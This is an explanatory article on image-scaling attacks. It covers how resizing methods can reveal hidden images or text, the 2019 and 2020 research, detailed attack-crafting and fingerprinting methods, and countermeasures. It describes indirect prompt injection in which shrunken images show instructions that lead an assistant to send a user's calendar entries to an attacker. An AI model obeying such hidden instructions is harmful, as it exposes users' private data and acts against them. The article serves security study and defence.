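# Image-scaling attacks that reveal hidden instructions during preprocessing

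## How images are resized, and how text in an image can instruct a model

An image-scaling attack uses a picture that looks harmless at full size but shows different content once software shrinks it. Researchers first demonstrated the attack in 2019 against image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories. In 2025 security researchers used it against AI assistants. In these attacks, the shrunken picture shows text that the assistant may follow as an instruction.

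In a typical case, someone downloads a photo and sends it to an assistant that can also read their calendar and send email. The photo is larger than the assistant's model accepts, so software shrinks it first. Shrinking reveals an instruction, illegible in the original, to send the calendar entries to a stranger's address. The model reads the instruction and sends the entries, but the person has seen only the original photo. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, in which the security company Trail of Bits reports its own tests, describes an attack of this kind on a command-line version of Google's Gemini.

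The source image is the harmless picture that the attacker wants people to see, and the target image is the text or picture that should appear after shrinking. The attacker crafts an attack image from these two. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) requires the attack image to look the same as the source image and to shrink to the target image. The model input is whatever reaches the model after all resizing and other processing.

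### Pixels, and why software shrinks pictures

A digital image is a rectangular grid of pixels, each represented by one or a few numbers. In an 8-bit greyscale image, each pixel has a value from 0 for black to 255 for white. In a colour image, each pixel has three such values, for red, green and blue. Pillow's *Concepts*, part of the manual for a widely used Python image library, describes these as separate bands, and many operations handle each band separately. One grid of brightness values is therefore enough to explain resizing.

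Downscaling makes an image smaller by computing each new pixel from some of the old ones. The scaling ratio, written β, is the original width or height divided by the new width or height. At β = 4 in both directions, each new pixel replaces a block of 4 × 4 = 16 old ones.

Software resizes images for several reasons. One is that older computer vision systems accept only one input size. Trail of Bits notes that this constraint is less common in newer models, but that the systems around a model may still impose their own limits.

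Cost is now a major reason for resizing images. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, Claude models process an image in blocks of 28 × 28 pixels, and each block counts as one visual token, a unit of input that the customer pays for. A 3840 × 2160 image would need 138 × 78 = 10,764 tokens at full size. The highest-resolution models accept at most 4,784 tokens per image, so the image is shrunk to 2576 × 1449. At Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million tokens, a thousand such images cost about $19; without the cap, they would cost about $43. Similarly, according to OpenAI's developer guide, GPT-6 Astra's "high" detail setting shrinks a 2048 × 2048 image to 1600 × 1600 to stay within a limit of 2,500 patches.

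An app may also shrink a photo before the provider resizes it again, because the Claude service rejects images with a side longer than 8,000 pixels and Anthropic advises developers to resize images before sending them, partly to get faster answers. The model works from the final copy, which matters even without an attack. The pixel positions Claude returns refer to the resized image and will be off target on the original, so Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* includes code for converting them.

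### Four ways to compute a smaller image

A downscaling method needs a rule for how much each nearby original pixel counts towards a new pixel. That weighting rule is the kernel. Four methods matter here:

- **Nearest-neighbour** copies the single original pixel closest to the new pixel's position and ignores all the others.
- **Bilinear** takes a weighted average, in its basic form over the 2 × 2 original pixels around that position, and closer pixels count more.
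- **Bicubic** does the same over 4 × 4 pixels, with weights that follow a cubic curve. The pixels near the centre dominate, and those at the edge can even have slightly negative weights.
- **Area scaling** takes the plain average of all the original pixels that the new pixel replaces. Pillow's name for it is "box".

A single row of pixels is enough to show how much the choice matters. Take eight pixels of light grey, all with brightness 200, and let an attacker turn the third one black:

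200, 200, **0**, 200, 200, 200, 200, 200

Shrinking the row to two pixels makes β = 4. The first new pixel replaces the first four old ones, and its centre falls exactly between the second and the third. Nearest-neighbour has to round to one of them, and in this example it takes the third pixel of each group.

| Method | Old pixels that count towards the first new pixel | First new pixel | Second new pixel |
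|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | The third only | 0 | 200 |
| Bilinear, basic form | The second and third, equally | 100 | 200 |
| Bicubic, basic form | All four, mostly the second and third | about 80 to 90 | 200 |
| Area scaling | All four, equally | (200 + 200 + 0 + 200) / 4 = 150 | 200 |

With nearest-neighbour, altering one pixel in eight turned half of the new row black. The method read only two of the eight pixels, so the other six had no effect on the result. In two dimensions, at β = 4, it reads one pixel in sixteen, so an attacker can write the target image into about 6% of the pixels and leave the other 94% to show the source image. With area scaling, the same black pixel only dims the result from 200 to 150. To bring it down to 0, the attacker would have to blacken all four pixels, which would leave a black patch in the full-size picture too.

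Programs can implement the same named method differently. When Pillow resizes an image, its bilinear method uses every pixel that may contribute, over a window that widens as the image shrinks more. On the row above it produces 150 and 193, close to area scaling and far from the basic bilinear result. Nearest-neighbour also varies. *Geometric Image Transformations*, part of the manual for OpenCV, another popular library, lists an ordinary version and an "exact" one, and describes only the exact version as giving the same results as PIL, Pillow's predecessor. OpenCV's resize function defaults to bilinear, so a developer who accepts the default does not get area scaling, which is the hardest method to exploit and which the manual recommends as generally the best-looking choice for shrinking. Analysis published in 2020 traced the weakness to the unequal weight that scaling methods give to pixels.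 Where a few pixels determine the result, an attacker needs to change only those. Trail of Bits also relates the attack to aliasing, the false patterns that appear when software samples a detailed signal too sparsely.

### Models that read the text in a picture

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Software cuts each image into patches and turns them into tokens, which the model processes together with the tokens of the user's typed request. One of the main uses of such a model is reading text in images, such as receipts, screenshots and scanned letters. OpenAI lists this among the basic uses, along with answering questions about objects and colours.

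This ability lets an attacker write the hidden sentence in ordinary text, which the model can read as easily as a street sign. The sentence must be legible after the image is downscaled to the model's input size. OpenAI's advice to enlarge small text suggests that this is a real constraint.

### Why a model may obey what it was only asked to read

For the attack to work, the model must act on the hidden text as well as read it. This happens through indirect prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an AI system processes, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a recruiter who uses software in which a model scores CVs. One applicant adds hidden text to a CV telling the model to approve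 it for interview, and the model follows that text as an instruction instead of assessing it as part of the CV.

*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) distinguishes three parties in this kind of attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for the user, and an outside source the agent consults. It credits Greshake and colleagues with an early demonstration in 2023. The attacker controls only the source, which in an image-scaling attack is the picture. The user supplies the picture but did not write the instruction hidden in it and cannot see that instruction, so the injection is still indirect.

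Older software had a comparable weakness called SQL injection, in which text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database treats the visitor's text as data. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) attribute the problem to the architecture, in which the same layers process trusted instructions and outside content as one token sequence. Developers can train a model to give priority to its user and can mark outside content as data. David C thinks these measures lower the risk, but that there is a good chance nothing will ever remove it the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

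However, models do not follow every instruction they read. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 text injections against each of two open models and counted a success only when the answer materially carried out the injected instruction. Quoting the text, translating it or refusing it did not count. Of these attacks, 800 (40%) succeeded against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 569 (28%) against Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. Gupta and Tembey deliberately made the test set hard by replacing some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked, so these rates should not be expected in everyday use.

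With images, the gap between how often a model reads hidden instructions and how often it follows them can be much larger. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) generated images whose text becomes easier for a model to recover after heavy shrinking. They placed these images in web pages that AI agents had to use. The agents noticed the hidden instructions more often than with comparison images, but their behaviour changed as the attacker wanted in only about 4% of cases. How often a model can read hidden text is therefore a poor guide to how often it will do harm.

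How much harm hidden text can do depends on whether the model can make tool calls, which are actions it takes through other software, such as reading a calendar or sending an email. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the program around it carries it out. An assistant without tools can at worst give its user a false or slanted answer. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) points out that agents on the web also open pages, choose tools and make decisions, so the same hidden text can cause unintended actions or expose private information. The standard example in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) is a malicious email that gets an assistant to forward confidential messages to the attacker.

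David C's rule of thumb for estimating the damage is to imagine that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can use. The damage also depends heavily on whether the program asks the user before it acts. Trail of Bits stole calendar data in a demonstration that relied on tool calls being approved automatically. A confirmation prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the theft.

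### Faint text and adversarial noise

People have also hidden instructions in images without resizing. Faint text is present at full size, and people miss it only because its colour is close to the background, so raising the contrast reveals it. The Decoder reported an early example by Riley Goodside, who wrote an instruction in off-white on a white image. The image looked blank to people, but GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 vision model, followed the instruction and advertised a sale.

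This approach involves a tradeoff for the attacker, because whatever hides the text from people tends to hide it from the model as well. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, measured the effect on GPT-4-turbo, now an old model. In bright purple lettering, their twelve wordings produced the attacker's chosen output in 73% to 100% of attempts. When they matched the lettering to its background, the best configuration reached 64%. At the smallest lettering size they tried, none of 800 attempts worked, compared with 303 at the largest size in the same test. An image-scaling attack loosens this tradeoff because the model processes a different copy of the image from the one a person sees, so text that is illegible in the person's copy can be plain in the model's.

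Adversarial noise is a pattern of small pixel changes that an attacker tunes until a particular model gives the wrong answer. The pattern means nothing to a human reader at any size. To tune it, the attacker usually needs access to the model's internals to calculate how each pixel affects the output. On large models, this takes considerable computing power. Zhu (2025), in *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, compared this noise with plain text placed in an image, mainly on the open model Llava-Next-72B, and found that the text was more effective against large models and took much less computing power to produce.

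In an image-scaling attack, the resizing step produces the hidden content, which appears as ordinary legible text in the smaller image. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* stresses that the attacker can craft the original image without knowing the model's training data or internals. The attacker does need to know the downscaling method and the output size. The same image will produce the same text for any model that uses the same resizing software. The model affects the outcome only after the text has appeared, when it either treats the text as part of the picture or follows it as an instruction.

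## The first attacks on image scaling, 2019

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, published the first automatic method for making an attack image. Their program takes a picture of a sheep and a picture of a wolf, and computes a file that should look like the sheep to people but becomes the wolf when software shrinks it. They presented the method at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2019 and reported tests on three machine-learning frameworks, four commercial image-recognition services and five web browsers.

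Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017) had described the idea almost two years earlier in *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, a preprint of December 2017, and Li (2018) gave a talk on it at the hacker conference DEF CON China the following May. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) therefore dates the discovery to 2017. The preprint showed pictures of sheep that became a wolf or a cat when scaled down, and handwritten digits that became other digits, but it gave no general method for making them. The team was still writing software to combine two pictures automatically, and the preprint worked through an example only for nearest-neighbour scaling.

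### What the attacker wants

Xiao and colleagues describe an attack in terms of four images: the source image, the target image, the attack image and the output image, which the downscaling software produces from the attack image. The output image may differ slightly from the target image, and the attacker decides how much difference to tolerate. If the software does nothing else to the picture, the output image is also the model input.

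The attack has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, the attacker chooses both the source image and the target image, so a particular photo of a sheep has to turn into a particular photo of a wolf. In the weak form, the attacker chooses only the target, and the full-size image can be anything that looks as different from the target as possible, even a meaningless pattern. The weak form might confuse an automatic classifier, but a person who opens the file will probably notice something wrong, so an attacker who wants someone to pass on an ordinary-looking photo needs the strong form.

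People were already hiding one picture in another with steganography, the craft of hiding messages in ordinary files. The sender designs a code, and the receiver has to know it. In an image-scaling attack, the victim's own resizing software does the decoding, and the attacker mainly has to work out how that software behaves.

### Downscaling as two matrix multiplications

Nearest-neighbour, bilinear, bicubic and area scaling all compute a new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones. Xiao and colleagues read the source code of OpenCV and Pillow and found that both libraries do this in two passes, first shrinking the width and then the height. Each pass is a matrix multiplication. If the attack image A is a table of brightness values with m rows and n columns, and the output image D has m′ rows and n′ columns, then

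**D = L · A · R**

The matrix R has n rows and n′ columns. Each of its columns lists how much every old column of pixels counts towards one new column. The matrix L has m′ rows and m columns, and each of its rows lists how much every old row of pixels counts towards one new row. (These symbols come from Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, who restated the method a year later. Xiao and colleagues write CL and CR, and their text swaps the two directions, but the dimensions of the matrices leave no doubt about which is which.)

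For example, when Pillow shrinks four rows to two with its bilinear method, L is

| | Old row 1 | Old row 2 | Old row 3 | Old row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New row 1 | 3/7 | 3/7 | 1/7 | 0 |
| New row 2 | 0 | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |

The weights in each row add up to 1, so a uniformly grey picture stays the same grey. L and R depend on the method and the two sizes but not on the picture's content, so an attacker can compute them once and reuse them for any number of pictures.

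### Recovering the weights

An attacker could work out every weight in open-source software by reading the code, but this becomes tedious for large images and complicated methods. Xiao and colleagues found it quicker to have the software scale an identity matrix. The identity matrix I has ones on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, and multiplying a matrix by it changes nothing, so L · I = L. As an image, it is a black square with a thin white diagonal line. The attacker makes an m × m square of this kind, with white pixels of value 255, and has the software shrink only its height. The result is 255 · L, which the attacker divides by 255 to get the weights in L. Shrinking only the width of an n × n square gives R in the same way.

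The software stores whole numbers, so it loses a little precision. In the Pillow example, the first row of L should be 109.3, 109.3, 36.4 and 0, but the software returns 109, 109, 36 and 0. Divided by 255, these numbers add up to 0.996 instead of 1. Xiao and colleagues correct for this by rescaling each row to add up to 1, which gives 0.429, 0.429 and 0.142, compared with true values of 0.429, 0.429 and 0.143. The remaining error made no practical difference in their experiments.

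The shortcut works only if the attacker can run the resizing software and see the pixels it returns. Commercial recognition services return only labels, so attacking them requires a different method.

### Finding the smallest change

With L and R known, the attacker can state the strong form of the attack as an optimisation problem. Let S be the source image, T the target image and Δ the change the attacker makes, so that A = S + Δ. The attacker looks for the Δ that

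**makes ‖Δ‖₂ as small as possible,**

**while every pixel of L · (S + Δ) · R stays within ε × 255 of the same pixel of T,**

**and every pixel of S + Δ stays between 0 and 255.**

The expression ‖Δ‖₂ measures the total change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each pixel. A small value is meant to keep the attack image looking like the source image. The number ε limits how much the output image may differ from the target image. Xiao and colleagues used ε = 0.01, which allows a difference of 2.55 brightness levels out of 255, too little for a person to notice.

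A small case shows what the solution looks like. Take an 8 × 8 picture in which every pixel has brightness 200, and shrink it to 2 × 2 with nearest-neighbour scaling, so that β = 4. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the method takes the third pixel of each group of four. Then L has two rows:

0 0 **1** 0 0 0 0 0

0 0 0 0 0 0 **1** 0

R is the transpose of L. The product L · A · R keeps only four of the 64 original pixels, the ones where rows 3 and 7 cross columns 3 and 7, so these four determine the whole output. To get a target image with black in the top left and bottom right corners, the attacker sets the two corresponding pixels to 0 and leaves the other 62 alone. Changing any pixel that the method does not use would increase ‖Δ‖₂ without affecting the output.

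With other methods, the optimisation also determines how to divide the change among several old pixels. Suppose a bilinear method computes a new pixel as ¾ of one old pixel plus ¼ of its neighbour, both old pixels have brightness 200, and the target is 100. The attacker could lower the first pixel alone by about 133. Lowering the first by 120 and the second by 40 also reaches the target, but with a smaller sum of squared changes, 16,000 instead of about 17,800. The best solution spreads the change in proportion to the weights, as long as this doesn't push any pixel below 0 or above 255.

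The strong form is a convex problem, so any solution that small adjustments cannot improve is also the best overall. Standard software for quadratic programming, which minimises squared quantities under constraints, can find it. In the weak form, the program starts from an enlarged copy of the target image and makes the change as large as possible. That problem is not convex, so Xiao and colleagues solved it with a toolbox for mixed convex and concave problems.

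### Splitting the problem into columns and rows

An 800 × 600 picture has 480,000 pixels in each colour channel, and each pixel is an unknown. The computation needed for quadratic programming grows at least with the square of the number of unknowns, so solving for all of them together is very slow. Xiao and colleagues split the problem by working backwards through the two passes of the resizing software.

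Suppose the source image is 800 pixels wide and 600 high, and scaling reduces it to 224 × 224. The program first shrinks only the width, which gives an intermediate picture 224 pixels wide and 600 high. For each of the 224 columns, it finds the smallest change that makes the column's 600 pixels shrink to the matching column of the target image. The altered intermediate picture then becomes the target for the rows. For each of the 600 rows of the source image, the program finds the smallest change that makes the row's 800 pixels shrink to the 224 pixels of the matching intermediate row. The altered rows together form the attack image.

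Each problem now has at most 800 unknowns. If the computation grew exactly with the square of the number of unknowns, the split would reduce it by a factor of about 500. The split slightly reduces precision, and sometimes a column or row has no solution within the tolerance. When Quiring and colleagues ran into this, they raised the tolerance in steps from 1 to as much as 50 brightness levels until the solver found a solution.

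*Scaling Camouflage* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up by largely the same team, tried two other ways of measuring the change. One counts how many pixels differ, and the other adds up the sizes of the differences without squaring them. The paper reported successful attacks on three local classifiers, two remote services and the object detector YOLO-v3.

### Tests on open software

Xiao and colleagues first tested the case in which the attacker knows the resizing method and the input size. They wrote image-classification programs for Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch, three frameworks widely used at the time. Each program used GoogleNet, a classifier that accepts only images of 224 × 224 pixels. The source was a 672 × 224 image of a sheep, and the target was a 224 × 224 image of a wolf. An attack counted as successful if the output image stayed within the tolerance and the classifier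 gave the wrong answer.

The attack worked with nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic scaling in all three frameworks, including every default setting. In the Caffe example, the classifier gave the attack image an 88.9% probability of being a white wolf, and its five highest scores matched those for the plain wolf picture to the fourth decimal place. A second attack image hid a cat. The classifier's top answer for the plain cat picture was lynx, at only 13%, and the attack image produced the same result. The sheep that people saw did not affect the classification.

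The test shrank the picture from 672 to 224 pixels in one direction, a scaling ratio of exactly 3, and kept its size in the other. Quiring and colleagues later found that when the ratio is an odd whole number, OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods place their sampling points exactly on single pixels and give the neighbours a weight of zero. TensorFlow's resizing code does this at every whole-number ratio. At a ratio of 3, these methods therefore behave like nearest-neighbour scaling, which is the easiest to attack, so the bilinear and bicubic results on those libraries probably only repeated the nearest-neighbour case.

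Xiao and colleagues did not establish whether the attack works against area scaling or against Lanczos, a more complex relative of bicubic scaling. They considered both rare in deep learning, and warned against calling a method safe just because their program had failed to produce an attack image for it. The caution was reasonable, but it left developers without the most useful advice, which was to use area scaling. Quiring and colleagues showed the following year that area scaling gives strong protection, and used signal processing to explain why.

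### Finding a service's hidden settings

Commercial recognition services do not disclose how they resize images. Xiao and colleagues guessed that the number of plausible settings was small. Most common classifiers of the time took square images with sides between 201 and 300 pixels, and most developers used nearest-neighbour, bilinear or bicubic scaling from either OpenCV or Pillow. An attacker could therefore try all 600 combinations (100 sizes × 2 libraries × 3 methods).

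The team used the attack itself to test the possible combinations. They built probe images, each a white picture hiding a small animal that appears only if the service uses a particular combination. If the service reports that animal, it probably uses that combination. Otherwise, the attacker tries the next probe.

The team divided the white picture into four regions and hid a zebra, a dog, a rat and a cat in them, each for a different combination. In one published example, the same probe shows only one of the animals at each size when shrunk to 201, 202, 203 and 204 pixels. Testing four combinations per probe reduced the search from 600 probes to 150, which took a few minutes at most. More animals per probe would reduce the number further, but each would be smaller and harder for the service to recognise.

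The search found likely scaling settings for all four services the team tried: Microsoft Azure, Baidu, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud service) and Tencent. Each used an ordinary input size with OpenCV's bilinear or bicubic method. None of the companies had published its settings, but attack images built from the inferred settings worked, which suggests they were right or close enough. Keeping the settings secret had therefore given the services very little protection. In 2025, Trail of Bits used the same principle to fingerprint AI assistants.

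### 935 attack images against four services

For a larger test, the team collected 935 pictures from the internet in 17 categories, none of which contained sheep or animals that resemble sheep. They cropped each picture to 800 × 600 pixels and hid the same image of a sheep in it. These dimensions are not whole multiples of common input sizes such as 224, so the bilinear and bicubic methods had to blend pixels. In that respect, this test was harder than the one on open software.

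| Service | Answer for one picture of a sheep with a hidden wolf | Answers for 935 pictures with a hidden sheep |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | Grey wolf, 94% | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |
| Aliyun | Grey wolf, 49%; white wolf, 30% | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |
| Tencent | Grey wolf, 88% | "Sheep" or "goat" ranked first for all |
| Azure | Caption "a close up of a wolf", 71%; tag "wolf", 98% | Tag "sheep" with over 90% confidence for more than 60% |

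The attack's result on Azure is weaker and harder to compare. The other services returned a ranked list of categories, while Azure returned a description and a set of tags, in which "sheep" might be missing or appear beside other words. Xiao and colleagues counted a missing "sheep" as zero confidence, and they do not explain why so many of the images did less well on Azure. The attack is still practical there, since it gets a confident wrong tag in more than half of all cases.

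The test covered 935 source images but only one target image, a sheep in the centre of the frame. The sheep is a large, simple shape, and fine detail such as lettering might have survived less well.

A more serious gap is that the team did not test whether people would notice the changes. The program keeps the change as small as it can, but for some pairs of images the smallest change is still obvious, and Xiao and colleagues set no upper limit on it. In 2020, Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people, and most of the images went unnoticed only at scaling ratios above 5. The ratios in the 2019 test were roughly 2 to 4, depending on the service and the direction, so many of the 935 pictures would probably have looked odd to an attentive viewer, although the results are still convincing about what the services recognised.

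The team reported the problem to all four companies before publication. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed it and said they were working on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and was discussing possible solutions with the team. The paper does not record what any of them eventually changed.

### Web browsers

Browsers also shrink images when a web page displays them below their full size. Xiao and colleagues took a 672 × 224 image of a sheep with a hidden image of a wolf, built for OpenCV's bilinear method, and displayed it at 224 × 224 on a web page in Firefox, Edge, Internet Explorer 11, Chrome and Safari. Firefox and Edge produced the same result, and the other three browsers each produced their own. People viewing the same page in different browsers could therefore see different pictures.

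This version of the attack involves no AI model, and the person sees the small picture instead of the large one. Xiao and colleagues suggest two ways to abuse it. Someone could get an advertisement for illegal drugs past a moderation system that checks the full-size file, but have it appear to visitors with a certain phone. Someone could also send two parties a scanned contract that shows different terms in each party's browser. The team made no working example of either and had no evidence that anyone had used image scaling maliciously, including to get mislabelled pictures into training data unnoticed, another danger they mention.

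### What breaks the attack

The attack depends on exact pixel positions, so it can easily fail if the software alters the picture before shrinking it. Cropping first, for example, changes the dimensions, so the downscaling method reads different pixels from the ones the attacker prepared. Some of the effect can survive in special cases, such as when the crop keeps the picture's proportions and the method is nearest-neighbour. The standard PyTorch example that Xiao and colleagues reprint resizes first and crops afterwards, which only trims the edges of the hidden picture.

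Blurring or sharpening mixes each prepared pixel with its neighbours. The hidden picture may still appear, blurred or sharpened, with nearest-neighbour scaling, but it probably will not with bilinear or bicubic scaling, because the attack then relies on precise averages. Rotating the picture by an arbitrary angle is likely to destroy the hidden content, while flipping it may leave that content intact, since some methods treat left and right alike. Converting colour to greyscale interferes with the attack much as a filter does.

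These operations are not a dependable defence once the attacker knows about them. Each can be written as a matrix, and if the matrix has an inverse, the attacker can cancel the operation by applying the inverse to the attack image in advance. If the service hides its preprocessing, the attacker would first have to discover the operations, and the probe images would still have to work after passing through them.

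Other limits come from the pictures themselves, so knowing the software does not help the attacker overcome them. One is a small scaling ratio. With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker has to control about 6% of the pixels at β = 4, 25% at β = 2 and 59% at β = 1.3, where the hidden picture covers more of the file than the harmless one. The attacker can get around this by starting from a larger source image, but Xiao and colleagues pointed out in their 2017 preprint that an unusually large file may arouse suspicion.

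Brightness also limits the attack, and the worst case is a white source image with a black target image. With bilinear scaling, a weighted average of old pixels can be 0 (black) only if every pixel with a positive weight is 0, so the attacker has to turn all of those pixels from white to black. Even when a solution exists, the result is a white picture covered in dark dots. An attacker who can choose the images will therefore choose ones of similar brightness.

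### The proposed countermeasures

The simplest defence in the 2019 paper is to reject every image that does not match the model's input size, because the attack depends on downscaling. This is practical for a factory camera that always produces images of the same size, but not for a service whose users upload photos of all sizes.

Xiao and colleagues also suggest randomly deleting some rows and columns of pixels before shrinking the picture, so that the attacker cannot predict which pixels the scaling method will read. They did not test how well this stops the attack or how much it harms normal pictures, but they admit that a careless choice of rows and columns would reduce image quality.

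In the 2017 preprint, they had made a third suggestion, to switch to a more robust resizing method such as bicubic scaling. By 2019 their own program could defeat bicubic scaling, and the suggestion no longer appears. Later results on area scaling confirmed that the principle of switching to a more robust method was sound.

Their remaining proposals try to detect an attack instead of preventing it. Downscaling changes an attack image completely but leaves an ordinary photo looking much the same, so software can compare the picture before and after. One quick way is to compare colour histograms. The software converts the picture to greyscale and counts how many pixels have each of the 256 brightness values. It then enlarges the downscaled image to the original size, counts again, and computes the cosine similarity of the two lists of counts. The similarity is 1 if both pictures contain the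 brightness values in the same proportions and 0 if they share none. In the published example, an ordinary sheep photo scored 0.96 and the sheep with the hidden wolf scored 0.50.

A histogram shows how much of each brightness a picture contains but not where it is, so a photo and a scrambled copy of it score a perfect 1. To account for position, Xiao and colleagues added a measure they called colour scattering, which is the average distance of the pixels of each brightness value from the centre of the picture. They tested both measures on three attack images for each of their 935 pictures, with a wolf, a human face and a cat as targets. Ordinary pictures generally scored clearly higher than attack images, and the team concluded that both measures work well in most cases. However, they did not propose a cut-off score or report how many ordinary pictures would cause false alarms.

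Other researchers soon disagreed about the histogram. Kim, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Decamouflage*, called it invalid for detecting these attacks and wrote that its inventors had proposed it without experiments. The 2017 preprint did propose it without experiments, but the 2019 paper included them. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, found that it caught 94.5% of attacks that faintly altered the whole picture, with 1% false alarms, while colour scattering caught only 48.2%. They also found that detection drops sharply if the attacker first adjusts the target image's brightness values to match those of the source image, because the two histograms then look alike.

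Much of the disagreement arises from differences in how much of the picture the attacker changes. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* retested both measures on equal numbers of attack images and ordinary ones, so guessing would be right half the time. When the attack replaced the whole picture, the histogram was right 98.85% of the time and colour scattering 55.88%. When the attack added only a small patch, the figures were 50.44% and 51.56%. A line of hidden text in one corner of a photo also leaves most of the picture unchanged, so the histogram would probably miss it too.

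## Why the attack works and which resizing methods resist it, 2020

Xiao and colleagues showed that three common downscaling methods could all reveal a hidden picture, but they did not explain what the methods share. Quiring and colleagues explained it a year later, at the USENIX Security Symposium of August 2020. They found that the attack depends on how far apart the software samples the image and how many pixels it uses at each sampling point. A developer who knows both numbers can estimate how vulnerable a resizing method is without building an attack image. Konrad Rieck said in a press release from TU Braunschweig (2020), the team's university, that nobody had yet reported a real attack.

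### Aliasing on purpose

Engineers can treat an image as a signal, much like a sound recording. The brightness along any row of pixels is a sum of regular waves of different lengths. A clear sky consists mostly of long waves, while hair and printed text contain many short ones. A smaller image has too few pixels to represent the shortest waves.

The Nyquist–Shannon theorem gives the exact limit. Samples determine a signal unambiguously only if

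**f_T ≥ 2 · f_max,**

where f_T is the sampling rate and f_max is the highest frequency in the signal. Software that takes one pixel in four (β = 4) has a sampling rate of ¼ per original pixel, so the row must not contain any wave shorter than eight pixels. If it does, the samples fit more than one signal, and the smaller image may show a pattern that the original did not have. This is aliasing. For example, if thin stripes repeat every five pixels and the software takes every fourth pixel, each sample falls on a slightly different part of the stripe. The smaller image then shows broad stripes that repeat every five new pixels, which corresponds to 20 old ones.

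Aliasing is normally accidental, but Quiring and colleagues describe the attack as targeted aliasing because the attacker changes exactly the pixels that the software samples. These changes repeat every β pixels, which is half the shortest wavelength the sampling theorem allows. The pixels in between are unchanged, so a person looking at the full-size image sees fine speckle at most.

### A kernel that moves in steps

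Downscaling methods other than nearest-neighbour try to limit aliasing by averaging pixels around each sampling point. Quiring and colleagues describe them all with one formula. The kernel w is a window of weights that slides along a row s of old pixels, and its value at position t is

**(s ⋆ w)(t) = Σ w(t − u) · s(u),**

where the sum runs over all old pixels u. The weights are zero outside the window, so only about σ pixels count at a time. The software needs just one value for each new pixel, so it moves the window in steps of β. New pixel number p gets its value at position

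**g(p) = p · β.**

In the paper's example, a bilinear kernel with σ = 2 stops twice on a row of nine pixels. The software averages the third and fourth pixels at the first stop, which is midway between them, and copies the seventh pixel at the second stop, which is on that pixel. The other six pixels have no effect on the result. Some pixels are ignored like this whenever the step β is larger than the kernel width σ.

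Libraries differ in where they place the samples. Counting from 0, the TensorFlow version in the study placed sample p at p · β, while OpenCV places it at (p + 0.5) · β − 0.5, the centre of the block of pixels it replaces. At β = 4, the first sample is at position 0 in TensorFlow and 1.5 in OpenCV, so an attack image built for one has its altered pixels in the wrong places for the other. TensorFlow appears to have changed its formula since. In an example on the *tf.image.resize* page of its current manual, five pixels shrink to three, and the first new pixel is two thirds of the first old one plus one third of the second, the same weights that OpenCV's formula gives. If so, TensorFlow's bilinear method now reduces to nearest-neighbour scaling only at odd whole-number ratios, rather than at all whole-number ratios as before.

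### The share of pixels that matter

A short calculation shows how much of an image an attacker has to control. Suppose the smaller image has n′ × m′ pixels. Each one depends on at most σ × σ old pixels, so at most n′ · m′ · σ² old pixels affect the result. The original has βn′ × βm′ pixels, or n′ · m′ · β² in total. The share r of old pixels that matter is therefore

**r ≤ σ² / β².**

If the ratios or kernel widths differ between the two directions, the bound is σ_h · σ_v / (β_h · β_v), with one factor for each direction. For the fixed kernels in OpenCV and TensorFlow, it gives:

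| Method | Kernel width σ | β = 3 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 11% | 4% | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 44% | 16% | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | up to 100% | 64% | 16% |

For bicubic scaling at β = 3, the formula gives more than 100% because neighbouring windows overlap, so it counts some pixels more than once.

The attacker usually cannot change σ, but doubling the source image's width and height cuts the share to a quarter. The figures are upper limits, and the true share can be much lower. For example, at exactly β = 5, OpenCV's bilinear and bicubic methods behave like nearest-neighbour scaling, as they do at other odd whole-number ratios, so both have a share of 4%.

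The bound also suggests why many of the 935 pictures from the 2019 tests would probably have looked odd to people. For a 224 × 224 pixel output, their scaling ratios were about 3.6 and 2.7, so up to 42% of their pixels affect the output with bilinear scaling, and possibly all of them with bicubic scaling.

### Why covering every pixel is not enough

The attack can still succeed when the kernel covers every pixel, if some pixels have much more weight than others. With bicubic scaling at β = 4, the kernel covers the whole 4 × 4 block that a new pixel replaces, and the bound is 100%. In a common version of the method, the weights in one direction are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. In two dimensions, each weight is the product of a horizontal and a vertical one, so the four central pixels get 81/256 each (about 32%), the four corner pixels get 1/256 each, and the other eight get −9/256 each.

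If the whole block has brightness 200, the attacker can turn the new pixel black by lowering the four central pixels to about 42 and leaving the other twelve alone. With area scaling, the same change would lower the new pixel only to about 160. In 2025, Trail of Bits used this imbalance to attack bicubic scaling by adjusting the pixels with the highest weights.

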